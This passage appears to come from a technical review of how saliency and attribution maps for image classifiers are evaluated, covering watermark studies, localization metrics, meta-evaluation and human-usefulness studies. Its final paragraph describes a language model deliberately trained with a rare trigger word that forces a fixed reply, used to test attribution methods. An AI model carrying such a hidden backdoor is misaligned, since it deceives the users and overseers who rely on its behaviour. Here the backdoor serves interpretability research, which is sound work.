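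Planted signals also make it easier to measure how much a prediction depends on the signal, because the experimenter can generate the same image without it and doesn't have to invent a plausible replacement. But if an image has the same watermark in two corners, removing one may leave the prediction unchanged even if the model uses both.

The area under the curve is less useful on a planted benchmark because it requires both images on which the model depends on the mask and images on which it doesn't, and a good benchmark is designed to exclude the latter.

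### Watermarks that the model had no reason to use

Even if the model uses the planted signal, a map may mark that signal for another reason. The February 2026 watermark study by Clark and colleagues illustrates this concern by comparing networks trained with an informative watermark, an uninformative one, or none.

The networks had learned different things. Those trained with the informative watermark had a classification ROC area of 0.92 on similar images, but only 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Those trained with the uninformative watermark had an area of 0.89 on both sets.

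The maps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, which is the same as dividing mass accuracy by the mask fraction. For all three kinds of network, the ratio was typically around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it didn't. The highest ratios came from the networks trained only on images without watermarks.

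The edge filter and the raw image produced similar distributions. Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures looked the same and the networks were equally accurate, but several methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without a watermark. This suggests that these methods responded largely to raw pixel values. Deconvnet and one version of LRP still gave the watermark more importance.

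A saliency map can therefore score twice the chance level on a planted signal even if the model learned nothing from that signal. For the example image, which has a mask fraction of 0.16, that would be a mass accuracy of 0.32. Clark and colleagues see the same risk with artificial lesions inserted into medical images, and they call for signals that blend into the background.

The maps in this experiment may still have been faithful, because a watermark can change a network's output even if the network never saw one in training. The networks trained without watermarks dropped from a ROC area of 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half of the images had a watermark. A correct map of such a network might therefore mark the watermark. This makes the study stronger evidence against using maps to tell what a model has learned than against using them to tell what affects its output.

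Highlighting whatever stands out also can't explain the best scores on CLEVR-XAI. Each scene contains several similar solids, and a method that worked this way would have spread its relevance more evenly among them. LRP put 85 percent of its relevance on the target object and only 11 percent on all the others combined.

The experiment also raises a problem for union masks. The informative watermark always appeared in the same place, so its absence was evidence for "cat", yet the empty area received only about average importance. Brandt and colleagues likewise found that attribution methods fail to explain classifications that depend on a feature's absence. Maps may therefore highlight only the visible half of a union mask even when the model uses both halves.

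### Do better-localized maps help people?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared localization scores with how well people performed using the maps. They showed 320 lay participants an image, a classifier's label and its confidence, and, in most groups, a visual explanation. The participants then decided whether the label was correct.

For 150 photographs from ImageNet and 150 from a collection of dog breeds, the researchers computed the pointing game, IoU and box-based localization success against hand-drawn boxes. They then correlated these scores with the participants' accuracy:

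| Maps and photographs | Pointing game | IoU | Localization success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM, dogs | between −0.12 and 0.07 | between −0.12 and 0.07 | between −0.12 and 0.07 |
| Extremal perturbations, both collections | between −0.12 and 0.07 | between −0.12 and 0.07 | between −0.12 and 0.07 |

Extremal perturbations is a 2019 method by Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi. The highest correlation, 0.22, accounts for only about 5 percent of the variance in accuracy. With 150 images, a correlation must be at least about 0.16 to be distinguishable from zero, and only two of these results reach that threshold.

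The true relationship could be somewhat stronger. The study guaranteed only two participants for each combination of image and explanation, so accuracy for a single image is noisy, which weakens any correlation. The classifier had also labeled all 150 images correctly, so the correct answer was always to accept the label. The correlations therefore can't show whether well-localized maps help people catch the classifier's mistakes.

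In the same study, one group saw maps from a salient-object detector, which highlights whatever stands out in a picture and doesn't use the classifier. On ImageNet, including altered images designed to fool the classifier, this group was 72.1 percent accurate, compared with 72.6 percent for people shown Grad-CAM maps and 73.9 percent for those shown extremal perturbation maps. These differences were not statistically significant. People who saw three similar training images instead of a map were 76.1 percent accurate.

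A high localization score is therefore weak evidence that a map is useful. The score may still measure correctness, since a correct map may not help with this task. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) defines explanation quality as agreement with an expert's mask and excludes broader human usefulness from its claim.

### Testing the metrics themselves

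*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a library that tests evaluation metrics by adding noise to either the image or the network's weights. The metric's scores and its ranking of attribution methods should stay about the same when the noise is too weak to change the predicted class, and the scores should fall when the noise is strong enough to change it. MetaQuantus averages four measures of this behaviour into an overall result between 0 and 1.

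On ImageNet, mass accuracy scored 0.58 and the pointing game 0.54. Both did poorly mainly because strong noise often did not lower the score. In the two tests, the score fell in 57 and 36 percent of comparisons for mass accuracy, and in 20 and 3 percent for the pointing game.

The paper's explanation is that the masks are large, so a map can hit them even after noise has scrambled it. On a customized version of MNIST with smaller boxes, the overall results rose to 0.69 for the pointing game and 0.62 for mass accuracy. But this improvement came from only one of the two tests. In the other, strong noise lowered the pointing game score in only 0.1 percent of comparisons and mass accuracy in 22 percent, so mask size can't be the whole explanation.

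The pointing game's problem is partly that a map that already misses can't score any lower. The maps may also contribute, because if a method's original maps were barely better than chance, disrupting them would hardly lower any localization score, however good the metric.

In a further experiment with three networks and only two attribution methods, rank accuracy and top-k intersection did best, narrowly ahead of mass accuracy, while the pointing game did poorly. The paper also stresses that a metric can be reliable without being valid.

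#### Comparing a map with its reverse

In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) propose subtracting the score of a reversed map from the score of the original. The reversed map gives the highest pixel the lowest value, the second-highest the second-lowest, and so on. A map that scores the same as its reverse gets 0. They report that this makes existing metrics more reliable than comparing with a random map does.

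In the example, map B's rank accuracy stays at 1 because its reverse has no mask pixels among the top 16. Map A's becomes about −0.12 because its reverse scores 0.18, averaged over ties. This correction for mask size is useful, but comparing a map with its reverse adds no information about the model, so a map that copies a wrong mask would still get a perfect score.

#### Agreement between metrics

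Agreement between several metrics does not necessarily make a result more trustworthy, because the metrics may measure nearly the same thing. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, by Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, compared 14 metrics on nine attribution methods and three trivial maps. Two pairs of metrics were so highly correlated that one of each pair may be redundant. The paper found no significant correlation between metrics from different families, such as robustness and faithfulness.

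None of the 14 is a localization score, so the closest evidence is from CLEVR-XAI, where mass accuracy and rank accuracy ordered the methods similarly for most masks. This agreement is only limited support because both scores use the same mask. In the cases with a margin or a second square, mass accuracy, rank accuracy and IoU agree exactly, and all three penalize a faithful map.

Faithfulness metrics, which test a map against the model's output, can also favor uninformative maps. Stassin and colleagues found that two of them, which remove the highest-scored pixels and measure how the output changes, ranked random maps well on ResNet-50. None of the faithfulness metrics they tested consistently ranked all three trivial maps low. The results also changed considerably depending on whether black, white or random pixels replaced the removed ones, a choice that localization scores don't require.

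### The case for scores on controlled data

Lee and colleagues defend synthetic tests by arguing that researchers can blame a bad score on the attribution method only if they know how the model behaves. Several of their tests use small networks whose weights they set by hand. In one, some inputs add the same amount to every class score, and the network's last step cancels that amount out, so a correct method should give those inputs no relevance.

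The version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used attribution library, failed this test badly, with an average squared relevance of 62.9 instead of 0 on the irrelevant inputs. Lee and colleagues traced this to a misplaced normalization step, and their correction reduced the error to 0. With an ordinary photograph, nobody could have ruled out that the model used those inputs.

Hand-built networks can also mislead by ranking methods differently than trained networks do. In another test, where one input cancels the effect of another, Integrated Gradients had a larger error than a version of LIME on the hand-built network (0.175 versus 0.092) but a smaller one on a trained network (0.060 versus 0.113). Lee and colleagues suspect that the hand-built network concentrates the cancellation in single neurons, which drives their gradients to zero, while a trained network spreads it over many.

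There is also some evidence that the ranking of methods can be more stable than their scores. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a language model, the second more aggressively, to give a fixed reply whenever a rare trigger word appeared in the prompt. The share of relevance on the trigger word rose from 0.08 in the first version to 1.00 in the second for a method that removes one word at a time, and from 0.02 to 0.37 for LIME. All five methods they tested ranked in the same order for both versions.
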